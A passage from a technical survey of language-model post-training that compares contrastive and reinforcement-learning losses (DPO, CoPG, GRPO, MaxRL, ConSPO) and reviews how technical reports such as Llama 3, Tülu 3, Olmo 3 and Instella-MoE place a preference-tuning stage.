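The PPO term raises a response's probability more the further its reward exceeds the expected reward, so an inflated score from the reward model causes a large update in the wrong direction. The DPO term uses only which response was preferred, and its updates shrink as the policy's margin in favor of that response grows. If human labelers preferred a plain answer to a flashy one that the reward model scores too highly, the DPO term counteracts the PPO update toward the flashy answer. It helps much less if the same reward model also labels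 the pairs, because both terms then share its errors.

*Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) is a different method with the same name. It adds auxiliary rewards to the objective behind DPO and then derives a preference loss, with no PPO term. Joint training can also be done without preferences. For example, *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes a stage that optimizes outcome rewards and on-policy distillation together.

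Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), from the company Cohere, doesn't add two losses. It is a single loss that is both contrastive and a form of reinforcement learning. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, wanted to optimize any numerical reward, such as the result of a software test, on a fixed dataset. Their method takes two responses to the same prompt, each with a reward, and in practice minimizes a squared error:

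$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPG}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) - \big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The loss is zero when the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses equals the gap between their actual rewards. The derivation of DPO relies on this equality. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that the RLHF optimum is the only policy that satisfies it for every pair, assuming the dataset covers every response the reference policy could give.

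In the earlier worked example, DPO produced a margin of 0.6. CoPG keeps widening that margin if the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by 1, but narrows it if the rewards differ by only 0.5. DPO would widen it in both cases. Setting every reward gap to 0.5 gives IPO, which uses the same target for all pairs.

CoPG also shows why ordinary policy gradient methods don't work on stored data. These methods subtract a baseline from the reward. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses is zero, so a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged. With responses from another source, that average generally isn't zero, so the baseline changes the result of training. CoPG uses the other response's reward, adjusted for the KL penalty, as the baseline, which keeps the optimum correct for stored responses.

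A small experiment compared the methods on three possible responses with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, using data that came mostly from the worst response. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 71%, 26% and 4%. CoPG found this policy. A policy gradient without a baseline made the starting policy worse, and one with the usual baseline, the policy's expected reward, converged to a suboptimal policy. IPO also missed the optimum because it turns rewards into preference probabilities, which changes the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards.

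Flet-Berliac and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model as the true measure of quality. They tuned $\beta$ separately for each method. CoPG reached a higher reward than IPO or DPO, and did so sooner. DPO did worst. CoPG probably did better because it used the size of the difference in reward between summaries, while DPO and IPO used only which summary scored higher. The result shows that CoPG optimizes a given reward well, but not that people would prefer its summaries, since the same reward model was used for training and evaluation. The experiments also used only offline data, which GRPO and PPO don't normally train on.

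### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimize, with quality declining as the policy moves away from the reference model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize text with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and compared win rates at different KL divergences from the reference model. Win rates rose at first, then fell as the divergence grew, much as they do in RLHF. With some settings, the decline began before the first pass through the data ended.

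A likely cause is the gap in coverage described earlier. As training widens the margins on the dataset's pairs, the policy may also drift toward responses that are not in the dataset.

The CoPG experiments show how hard such a decline in quality is to notice. At the lowest values of $\beta$, the reward of CoPG's summaries dropped sharply, with no sign of overfitting in the validation loss. DPO's reward also dropped when $\beta$ was too low. The policies had not learned to exploit the reward model, since their summaries scored worse on the same reward model that supplied the training signal. The problem could be detected only by generating new summaries and scoring them.

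Online training provides such samples, and a low score can correct a bad response as soon as it appears. But online training can't correct a response that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model that labeled the training pairs, with a correction for length, to choose their best checkpoint for general instructions. Their separate tests with GPT-4 as the judge are therefore better evidence of improvement than the reward.

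### GRPO as a contrastive loss

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO is a form of DPO. For example, a checker might give each response in a group of two a reward of 1 or 0. If one response is right and the other wrong, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the right response gets an advantage of $(1-0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and the wrong one $(0-0.5)/0.5 = -1$. The update raises the probability of the right response and lowers that of the wrong one with equal weight, as DPO does with a preference pair. If both are right or both are wrong, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

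A useful pair needs one success and one failure. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, two independent attempts form such a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% for a problem it solves half the time and 18% for one it solves 90% or 10% of the time.

With a larger group, the gradient becomes a comparison of averages. Let $\hat p$ be the share of right responses, and let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the average log-probability gradients of the right and the wrong ones. Before clipping, and leaving aside adjustments for length, GRPO moves the policy along

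$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

The difference between the two averages equals the average difference over all pairs of one right and one wrong response. For example, three right and five wrong responses give 15 pairs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states the result as a theorem: with rewards of 0 and 1 and no clipping, the gradients of GRPO and DPO are built from the same pairwise differences and differ only in the positive weight on each.

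The square root is also the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses this fact to relate GRPO to two of its variants. DAPO discards groups with zero standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide rewards by the standard deviation, so the weight on the difference becomes $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. In groups of 16, an evenly split group then gets about 4.3 times the weight of a group with one right response, compared with 2.1 times under GRPO.

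### Evidence from groups of two

Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit of a group in GRPO to the similarity between its responses. The gradients of responses to the same prompt from the same model have much in common, including random variation, so subtracting one gradient from another cancels part of that variation. The usual explanation instead treats the group's average reward as an estimate of how well the policy normally does, which implies that a group of two should work badly because two responses give a very poor estimate.

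This explanation depends on how similar the gradients are. If right and wrong responses have equally variable gradients with correlation $\rho$, subtracting one from the other multiplies the variance by $2(1-\rho)$, which reduces it only when the correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8 the variance falls to 40% of the original, while at 0.3 it rises to 140%. Wu and colleagues argue that responses to the same prompt are substantially correlated, and note that the benefit may disappear when they are not.

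One study compared groups of 2 and 16 responses on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems. Training with groups of 2 used 12.5% as many responses and 21% as much time as training with groups of 16, but kept 98.1% of the average performance on five benchmarks.

That percentage is inflated because it includes what the models could do before training. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model started at 65.1% on MATH-500 and reached 76.0% when trained with groups of 16 and 74.4% with groups of two, so the smaller groups achieved about 85% of the larger groups' gain. On AIME 2025, a harder test, they achieved only about 54% of the gain in average accuracy. For a Qwen model of the same size, which started at 31.8% on MATH-500, they achieved about 97.5% of the gain on that benchmark.

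The experiment shows that GRPO doesn't need large groups to learn, but it doesn't prove that the contrastive explanation is right. With two responses, an advantage of +1 or −1 is a response's own reward minus the other's. This subtraction uses reinforcement learning's well-known leave-one-out baseline, which gives the correct gradient on average at any group size. Flet-Berliac and colleagues had already shown that their contrastive gradient is identical to the leave-one-out gradient for two fresh samples, so both the contrastive and the reinforcement learning descriptions fit the same update.

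### Where the comparison with DPO stops

DPO gives a pair less weight as the margin between its two responses grows. GRPO's weight depends only on how many responses in the group are right, so a right response that is already far more likely than the wrong ones gets the same weight as one that is barely more likely. GRPO's training signal still fades eventually, because the policy produces fewer wrong responses as it improves, and groups in which every response is right give no signal.

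GRPO and DPO also use different scores. GRPO divides each token's current probability by the probability it had when the response was generated, and clips this ratio. DPO compares the probability of the whole response with its probability under a reference model that normally stays fixed. Without a KL penalty, GRPO has no target margin or fixed reference to limit how far the policy moves.

DPO can also use responses that the model being trained would almost never write. If the model always fails a problem, it learns nothing from that problem under GRPO, but a developer using DPO can pair a stronger model's solution with one of the failed attempts. The simple formula for GRPO assumes rewards of 0 and 1. With graded rewards, each response is weighted in proportion to how far its reward is from the group's average.

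*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* tries to make GRPO more like a conventional contrastive method. Its algorithm, ConSPO, scores each response by its average log-probability per token and uses an InfoNCE loss to compare each correct response with all the incorrect ones. The loss should have the strongest effect on correct responses that score close to the incorrect ones, and on the incorrect responses with the highest scores. It also requires a small margin between the scores of correct and incorrect responses, which grows during the first part of training.

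The table gives the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks after training DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 33.5 |
| GRPO | 40.0 |
| Best other variant of GRPO tested | 42.8 |
| ConSPO with a plain score difference instead of InfoNCE | 42.7 |
| ConSPO with GRPO's clipped scores | 43.4 |
| ConSPO | 44.4 |

ConSPO also beat GRPO on four other models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, by 1.8 to 3.7 points. These methods all train on fresh responses, so the choice of loss can still change scores by a few points when the data are online. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may favor methods whose results vary more.

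The cause of ConSPO's advantage is less certain than the advantage itself, but much of the gain may come from giving more weight to difficult questions. The experiments used a temperature of 10, which makes the InfoNCE loss nearly insensitive to differences in score. Even a large gap of 0.5 in average log-probability would change the weight on a wrong response by only 5%, so the loss mainly changes the weight on each question. In a group of 16 responses, the total upward push is about 0.94 when only one is right and 0.5 when only one is wrong. The plain score difference gives both groups a weight of 0.24.

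### One loss for every training stage

If wrong responses mainly stabilize the gradient, reinforcement learning might work without them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the SFT loss for everything from pretraining to reinforcement learning. This loss already applies to pretraining text and demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, the policy samples responses, a program checks them, and the policy trains on the correct ones as if they were demonstrations.

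The method builds on maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL), which increases the logarithm of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the policy solves problem $x$, the gradient of its logarithm is

$$\sum_{\text{correct } y} \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The fraction is the probability of a response given that it is correct, so this is the SFT gradient on the policy's own correct responses. In practice, each correct response gets a weight of one divided by the share of correct responses in its group, and each incorrect response gets zero. If one response in four is correct, the weights are 4, 0, 0 and 0, whereas GRPO would give advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. MaxRL does not meet the third condition for a contrastive objective, because its gradient never directly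 lowers the probability of a response.

Dropping the wrong responses sounds like a large sacrifice, but with on-policy data it doesn't change the average direction of the update. Over all the policy's own responses, the log-probability gradients average to zero. The right responses' average gradient $\bar g_+$ and the wrong responses' average gradient $\bar g_-$ must therefore cancel when weighted by how often each occurs:

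$$p\,\bar g_+ + (1-p)\,\bar g_- = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar g_- = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\bar g_+$$

At a success rate of 20%, the average gradient of the wrong responses is exactly −0.25 times that of the right ones, so lowering the probability of wrong responses moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as raising the probability of right ones. Using both can still make the update less noisy when samples are limited, as Wu and colleagues argue.

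These methods differ in how much weight they give each problem. Plain reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the success rate $p$ on each problem. GRPO with large groups multiplies that gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and MaxRL multiplies it by $1/p$. These factors are 3.3 and 10 for a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, and 3.3 and 1.1 for one that it solves 90% of the time. MaxRL therefore concentrates on difficult problems, while GRPO also raises the weight on problems that the policy already solves most of the time.

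Because every source now uses the same loss, Song and colleagues can mix sources instead of training on them in separate stages. They tested this on a 124-million-parameter model, pretrained on 20 billion tokens of text and then trained on logic puzzles. The mixed runs added worked puzzle solutions to the last part of pretraining and kept some during reinforcement learning. The best mixed runs solved more puzzles than the best staged runs, including puzzles larger than any in training, but staged training was more accurate at intermediate compute budgets.

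Song and colleagues got more mixed results with a model of 760 million parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems, with up to 5% of its tokens drawn from general text, mathematics and code. Mathematics accuracy barely changed, and the model kept more of its earlier knowledge, but its coding accuracy fell. After further reinforcement learning on code, however, the 5% version outperformed the staged model on both coding benchmarks. A KL penalty toward the starting model did not give the same combination of benefits.

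None of these experiments included preference pairs. The system accepts only weights of zero or more, so it can't use a loss that directly lowers the probability of a rejected response. It could still learn from a reward model whose scores lie between 0 and 1, by giving better responses more weight. For preferences expressed as such scores, a separate contrastive stage might become unnecessary. Song and colleagues did not test this, and most of their runs trained on one reinforcement learning task at a time.

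The result that wrong responses add no new direction holds only when the policy itself wrote them, so it may not apply to a fixed preference dataset. Responses from other sources don't cancel in this way, and a rejected response can contain information that the chosen one lacks, as in Geng and colleagues' pairs from small models.

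## Technical reports that describe a contrastive stage

A developer building a complete model has to fit a contrastive stage in among other kinds of training. To repeat that stage, another team would need seven things:

1. The loss, including any added terms and any tokens left out
2. Its settings: β, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data
3. The number of pairs, the source of the prompts and the models that wrote the responses
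4. The method for deciding which response is better
5. The training stages before and after
6. An ablation, which here means a comparison with the same recipe minus the contrastive stage
7. The data, the code and the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after the stage

The ablation matters most for deciding whether the contrastive stage is worth repeating. Ideally it compares models trained with and without the stage after all later training is finished, because a gain from DPO is of little use if later reinforcement learning would have produced it anyway.

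### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes running DPO on its SFT models with a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. One of its two changes to the loss was to leave out formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response. Both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO raises the probability of the same tokens in one response and lowers it in the other. Meta suspected that this conflict could make a model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

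The second change was an SFT term on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2. In the earlier worked example with 20-token responses, DPO ended up pushing the chosen response's log-probability upward with a strength of 0.035. If the SFT term averages over tokens, it would add 0.2/20 = 0.01 to that, a fairly mild correction.

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released later in 2024, ran DPO between SFT and RLVR. Its loss divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens:

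$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

This loss combines SimPO's averaging over tokens with DPO's reference policy. It changes the meaning of β, so a report that gives β without the exact loss can mislead readers. For a response of $n$ tokens, a β of 5 in this formula has the same effect as a β of $5/n$ in ordinary DPO. That is 0.1, the value Llama 3 used, for a 50-token response, and 0.0005 for a 10,000-token response. In the worked example, where the log-ratios of the two responses differed by 6, ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1 gave a margin of 0.6. The length-normalized loss with a β of 5 would give 1.5 if both responses had 20 tokens, and 0.03 if both had 1,000.

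According to slides for Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, a pool of 22 models wrote the responses for Tülu 3's preference pairs, and GPT-4o judged them. Ai2 released the model weights, datasets, training code and evaluation tools, which allowed Geng and colleagues to run an experiment that replaced the preference pairs but kept Tülu 3's SFT model and prompts.

### Command A and LFM2

Cohere used preference training to finish Command A, a model for businesses. It first trained separate expert models for different skills and merged them into one. *Command A* (2025) reports that merging can leave faults and doesn't guarantee that people will like the result, so Cohere added a final "polishing" phase. A reward model trained on human preferences ranked completions, and Cohere then applied offline preference training to the merged model. It added preference data for instruction-following, mathematics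 and coding so that improving the tone would not weaken technical skill.

Cohere used the self-improving robust preference optimization (SRPO) loss and added two terms to keep the model from drifting, a squared penalty for moving away from the reference policy and an SFT loss. Cohere computed the SFT loss on a separate set of high-quality examples, whereas Llama 3's SFT term used the chosen responses. Using separate examples avoids the risk of training the model to imitate a response that was only the better of two.

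Liquid AI chose direct alignment for its LFM2 models partly because it allowed quick iteration (*LFM2 Technical Report*, 2025). The company started with about 1 million conversations from open and proprietary datasets. For each one, it sampled five responses from the SFT checkpoint and added the one or two already in the dataset. When responses tied, it favored the model's own to keep the data close to what the model would write. Filtering left about 700,000 conversations, which Liquid AI used with a family of length-normalized losses.

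In this design, the model's own response can be either the chosen or the rejected one, so authorship is a less reliable clue to the label.

Developers also disagree about where the stage belongs. For Llama 4, Meta ran a light DPO stage after online reinforcement learning, and Cohere similarly left preference training for the end. Ai2 kept DPO before reinforcement learning in its next models and tested that choice.

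### How Olmo 3 makes its pairs

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of a contrastive stage among these reports. It covers a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and presents preference tuning as contrastive learning that can improve reasoning. Earlier work had mostly used preference tuning to match human preferences, and most developers of open reasoning models had skipped it. One exception the report mentions is Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which had SFT and preference tuning but no reinforcement learning.

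Olmo 3 Think writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its training begins with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, many with reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. DPO comes next, followed by reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Programs check the answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts, and a language model scores the replies in general conversation.

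To make the preference pairs, the developers gave each prompt to Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B with thinking turned on, then used the 32B model's response as the chosen one and the 0.6B model's as the rejected one. This is Geng and colleagues' delta learning recipe with a much wider gap in ability between the models, and it needs no judge. The developers couldn't easily repeat Tülu 3's method because few openly available models produced visible reasoning. They removed chosen responses that covered unsuitable topics or named other companies' models, but left the rejected responses unfiltered because a faulty one may still provide a useful contrast.

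All versions use the length-normalized loss, with these settings:

| Setting | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 150,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| β | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Learning rate | $8\times10^{-8}$ | $7\times10^{-8}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs per training step | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 16,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |

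The learning rate rises over the first tenth of training and then falls steadily. For the 7B Think model, it is 1/125 of the rate Meta gives for Llama 3.

The developers also tried several dataset sizes, along with several learning rates, because the best number of pairs depended on the benchmark. In tests with non-thinking models, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on the logic benchmark ZebraLogic peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept improving with more pairs. More data on a subject didn't necessarily help with that subject, since increasing the share of coding prompts lowered coding scores.

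### The gain before and after reinforcement learning

One experiment tested whether the rejected responses were necessary. A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. The researchers suggest that the chosen responses were weaker than the examples the model had already seen. But Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks, so a mismatch in style or an unsuitable learning rate might also explain the drop. An SFT term like Llama 3's would have trained Olmo 3 on the same chosen responses, so it might have done harm.

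Ettinger and colleagues then ran the 7B recipe with and without DPO, using 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning each time. The averages cover ten benchmarks, four of which appear separately. GPQA tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Training | Average | GPQA | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 45.8 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
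| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 48.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 42.7 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 50.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO's gain was 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and 2.2 points after it, so most of the gain remained. DPO alone also scored higher on average than reinforcement learning alone, and it was quicker to run. For the 32B Think model, trying several DPO learning rates took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per run, not counting the time to generate the pairs, while the first reinforcement learning run took about five days.

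The 2.2-point gain is based on a single run of each recipe. About a third of it comes from GPQA, the noisiest benchmark in the suite, and without GPQA the gain would be 1.6 points. The recipe with DPO also had an extra stage of training, and the experiment doesn't show what the other recipe would have gained from the same amount of additional reinforcement learning.

DPO's advantage depended on the task. The model trained without DPO caught up on Omega, a mathematics benchmark that reinforcement learning targeted directly, but the DPO model kept its lead on AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning improved scores little. The model without DPO ended with higher scores only on IFEval and ZebraLogic, by half a point or less.

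In a further test, each model had up to 32 attempts at every AIME problem. The DPO model solved more problems than the SFT model even with many attempts, so DPO had done more than increase the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce. The DPO model should therefore be a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

Some of DPO's gains in the larger models later disappeared. The table gives scores for both 32B models after each stage. The final Think model is version 3.1, for which Ai2 extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps.

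| Benchmark | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: final | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

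DPO raised the Think model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.5 points. The score had fallen to 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and by 2,300 steps it was back to its level before DPO. The ablation on the 7B model stopped at 1,000 steps, so it may overstate how much of DPO's gain in conversation remains after a long run.

### Pairs for a model that answers directly

DPO had a much larger effect on Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a visible chain of reasoning. Many of the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B with thinking turned off, which scored 21.3 on AIME 2025. After DPO, the 32B Instruct model scored slightly higher, at 23.3. A model can therefore do better than the source of its chosen responses, as delta learning predicts. Earlier training may explain part of this result, because the Instruct models start from the Think model's SFT checkpoint.

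For these models, the developers added pairs that a language model had judged. They first updated the method behind UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 with a better judge, GPT-4.1, and newer models to write the responses. The resulting data did no better than the preference data from OLMo 2, the previous generation. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, which left little difference between the chosen and the rejected. They then included responses from weak models in every set and always used the worst response as the rejected one. The table shows the results for a development version of the 7B model, with averages over nine benchmarks. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

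| Preference data | Average | BigBench-Hard | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Judged pairs, first attempt | 55.4 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| Judged pairs with weak models and the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Improved judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

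The two kinds of pairs worked better together than either did alone, which Ettinger and colleagues take as evidence that the two kinds provide different signals. The size of the benefit is less certain, because about 70% of the improvement in the average over using the Qwen3 pairs alone comes from BigBench-Hard.

The final Instruct data also include 10,000 multi-turn conversations in which the chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last reply. This avoids pairs in which one version is better at one turn and worse at another.

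In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the judged pairs had similar length differences. A model trained on such data learns to write more, which may help with mathematics but is tiresome in ordinary conversation. The developers therefore handled length separately, removing conversational pairs in which the responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

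This made the model more concise and lowered its mathematics scores after DPO. But after reinforcement learning, the more concise 7B model performed better. Ettinger and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning limited its responses to 8,000 tokens, and a concise model could do more within that limit. If so, choosing the DPO checkpoint with the highest benchmark scores would have been a mistake.

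### The same pairs in another model

AMD provided something close to an independent test of this recipe in September 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. AMD used the pairs that Ai2 had released for the 7B Think model and kept the same β and learning rate, but doubled the number of pairs per training step to 256 and stopped after three-quarters of a pass through the data. Training therefore took about 440 steps, compared with about 1,170 for Olmo 3.

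At first, DPO made Instella-MoE less accurate than it had been after SFT. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers usually add mechanisms that spread the work evenly among the experts. AMD's researchers had set these mechanisms for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. Accuracy fell because the mechanisms kept changing the routing during DPO while the rest of the network barely changed.

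With these mechanisms on, the router's top-ranked expert differed from the SFT model's for 54% of tokens. Turning them off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then improved the model. The same recipe had caused no such problem in a model without experts. Another team could therefore copy the loss, the pairs and the main settings and still get a worse model.

AMD followed DPO with reinforcement learning on instruction-following alone. This raised the IFEval score but worsened performance in mathematics, so AMD went back to the DPO checkpoint and trained it with on-policy distillation instead. The teacher was the reinforcement learning model for instruction-following prompts and the DPO model for all other prompts. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks.

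| Model | Average | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.4 | 81.5 | 71.4 | 48.7 |
| DPO | 75.0 | 77.1 | 73.2 | 53.4 |
| Reinforcement learning from the DPO model | 74.0 | 84.1 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| Distillation into the DPO model | 75.7 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 54.3 |

DPO improved the average on these benchmarks by only 0.6 points. It improved a broader average by 1.1 points, from 71.6 to 72.7, but that average includes AlpacaEval 2, where DPO gained 5.9 points.

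The 4.4-point drop on IFEval is probably not due to chance. Both Olmo 3 Think models also scored lower on IFEval after DPO on pairs of this kind. In the experiments on Instruct data, the Qwen3 pairs alone lowered IFEval from 83.2 to 78.6, but adding the judged pairs brought it back to 83.0. This suggests that the pairs caused the drop, although the reason isn't obvious, since Qwen3 32B follows precise instructions far better than Qwen3 0.6B. In Instella-MoE, more than half of the IFEval gain from later reinforcement learning only recovered the points lost during DPO.

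Drawing every pair from the same two models has another possible weakness. Authorship always predicts the label, so the model in training can rely on superficial signs of which model wrote each response. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B underperformed when used to train a small OLMo 2 model. Its remedy is to draw responses from several models, which makes these signs less reliable. Olmo 3 Instruct's mixture of judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs may have had a similar benefit.

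### What other teams could reproduce

The table compares the six recipes and lists the details most useful for repeating each one.

| Model | Date | Loss | Place in the recipe | Useful details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | DPO with an SFT term | After SFT | β, learning rate, weight of the SFT term, masking of formatting tokens |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | Length-normalized DPO | Between SFT and RLVR | Sources of pairs, choice of judge, released data and code |
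| Command A | 2025 | SRPO with an SFT loss and a squared penalty | After merging of expert models | Ranking by a reward model, added data for technical skills |
| LFM2 | 2025 | Length-normalized direct alignment losses | After SFT | Sampling of responses, treatment of ties, number of conversations |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Length-normalized DPO | Between SFT and reinforcement learning | Settings, pairs, ablation before and after RLVR, released data, code and checkpoints |
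| Instella-MoE | 2026 | DPO | Between SFT and reinforcement learning | Settings, reused Olmo 3 pairs, routing fix, released code and checkpoints |

The pairs are often the hardest part to obtain because most developers of leading models keep them private. A description of the method helps but can't fully replace the data. Liquid AI, for example, describes its method clearly enough to imitate, but another team could not rebuild the same dataset because some of the conversations came from proprietary sources.

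Public data also let outsiders investigate what a contrastive stage taught a model. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, used Ai2's open post-training materials to trace unwanted behavior. Preference training can improve a model overall while weakening a safeguard in one context, and benchmark averages may not reveal this.

A good description can't easily replace an ablation that continues through reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues give scores before and after DPO, but every model in their reinforcement learning comparison starts from the DPO checkpoint, so their results don't show how much DPO contributed to the final model. AMD released the SFT checkpoint, so another team could run reinforcement learning from there and compare the results.

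Even the Olmo 3 report has gaps. Its table of DPO settings has no column for the 32B Instruct model, which Ai2 trained after the others. The developers also chose between checkpoints partly by "vibe tests", in which they read and judged the models' answers to a set of questions. These tests influenced the trade-off between conciseness and mathematics scores, so a team with the same data and code might reasonably choose a different checkpoint.

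## Technical reports that describe none, or do not say

Some technical reports describe every stage between the pretrained model and the released one, and none of those stages trains on preference pairs. That is good evidence that the developer didn't use DPO or a similar loss. Other documents give only a sentence or two about training, so the absence of any mention of such a loss is no evidence either way.

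GRPO also counts as a contrastive objective when rewards within a group differ, so a recipe without a separate contrastive stage can still train on comparisons.

### A recipe with two stages

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) is one of the clearest cases. It describes a JetBrains coding model that uses 2.5 billion of its 12 billion parameters for each token. Post-training consists of SFT followed by RLVR. The team ran this sequence twice, once for a version that answers directly and once for a version that reasons first.

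Each RLVR run used about 260,000 prompts, covering code, mathematics, tool use, instruction-following, logic puzzles and general knowledge. The algorithm is a variant of GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of 1 and the others get −0.33.

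Kojic and colleagues chose RLVR over RLHF because a program could check the answer to every prompt. They didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have dominated the training signal. This is a reason to avoid RLHF but not DPO, which also needs no separate reward model. Some of the checking involved judgment, because a language model graded free-form answers.

JetBrains released the SFT checkpoints as well as the final models, so another team could insert a DPO stage between SFT and RLVR and measure what it adds, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3.

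### From one pipeline to many specialists

Lambert argues that post-training recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three. In 2022 and 2023, most followed InstructGPT's three stages. Llama 3 and Tülu 3 added more stages in 2024, and DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the center of the recipe in 2025. R1 was trained with SFT on reasoning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, then SFT on filtered samples, and then a final round of reinforcement learning.

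In 2026, several developers began training many specialist models and merging them into one. Xiaomi introduced the merging method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The aim was to avoid a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill weakens another.

Xiaomi first trained a general model with SFT. Separate reinforcement learning runs then produced specialists in areas such as search, coding, mathematics and safety. In the last stage, a single student model wrote responses, and the specialist for each prompt's subject supplied its own probability for every token. The weight on a token is

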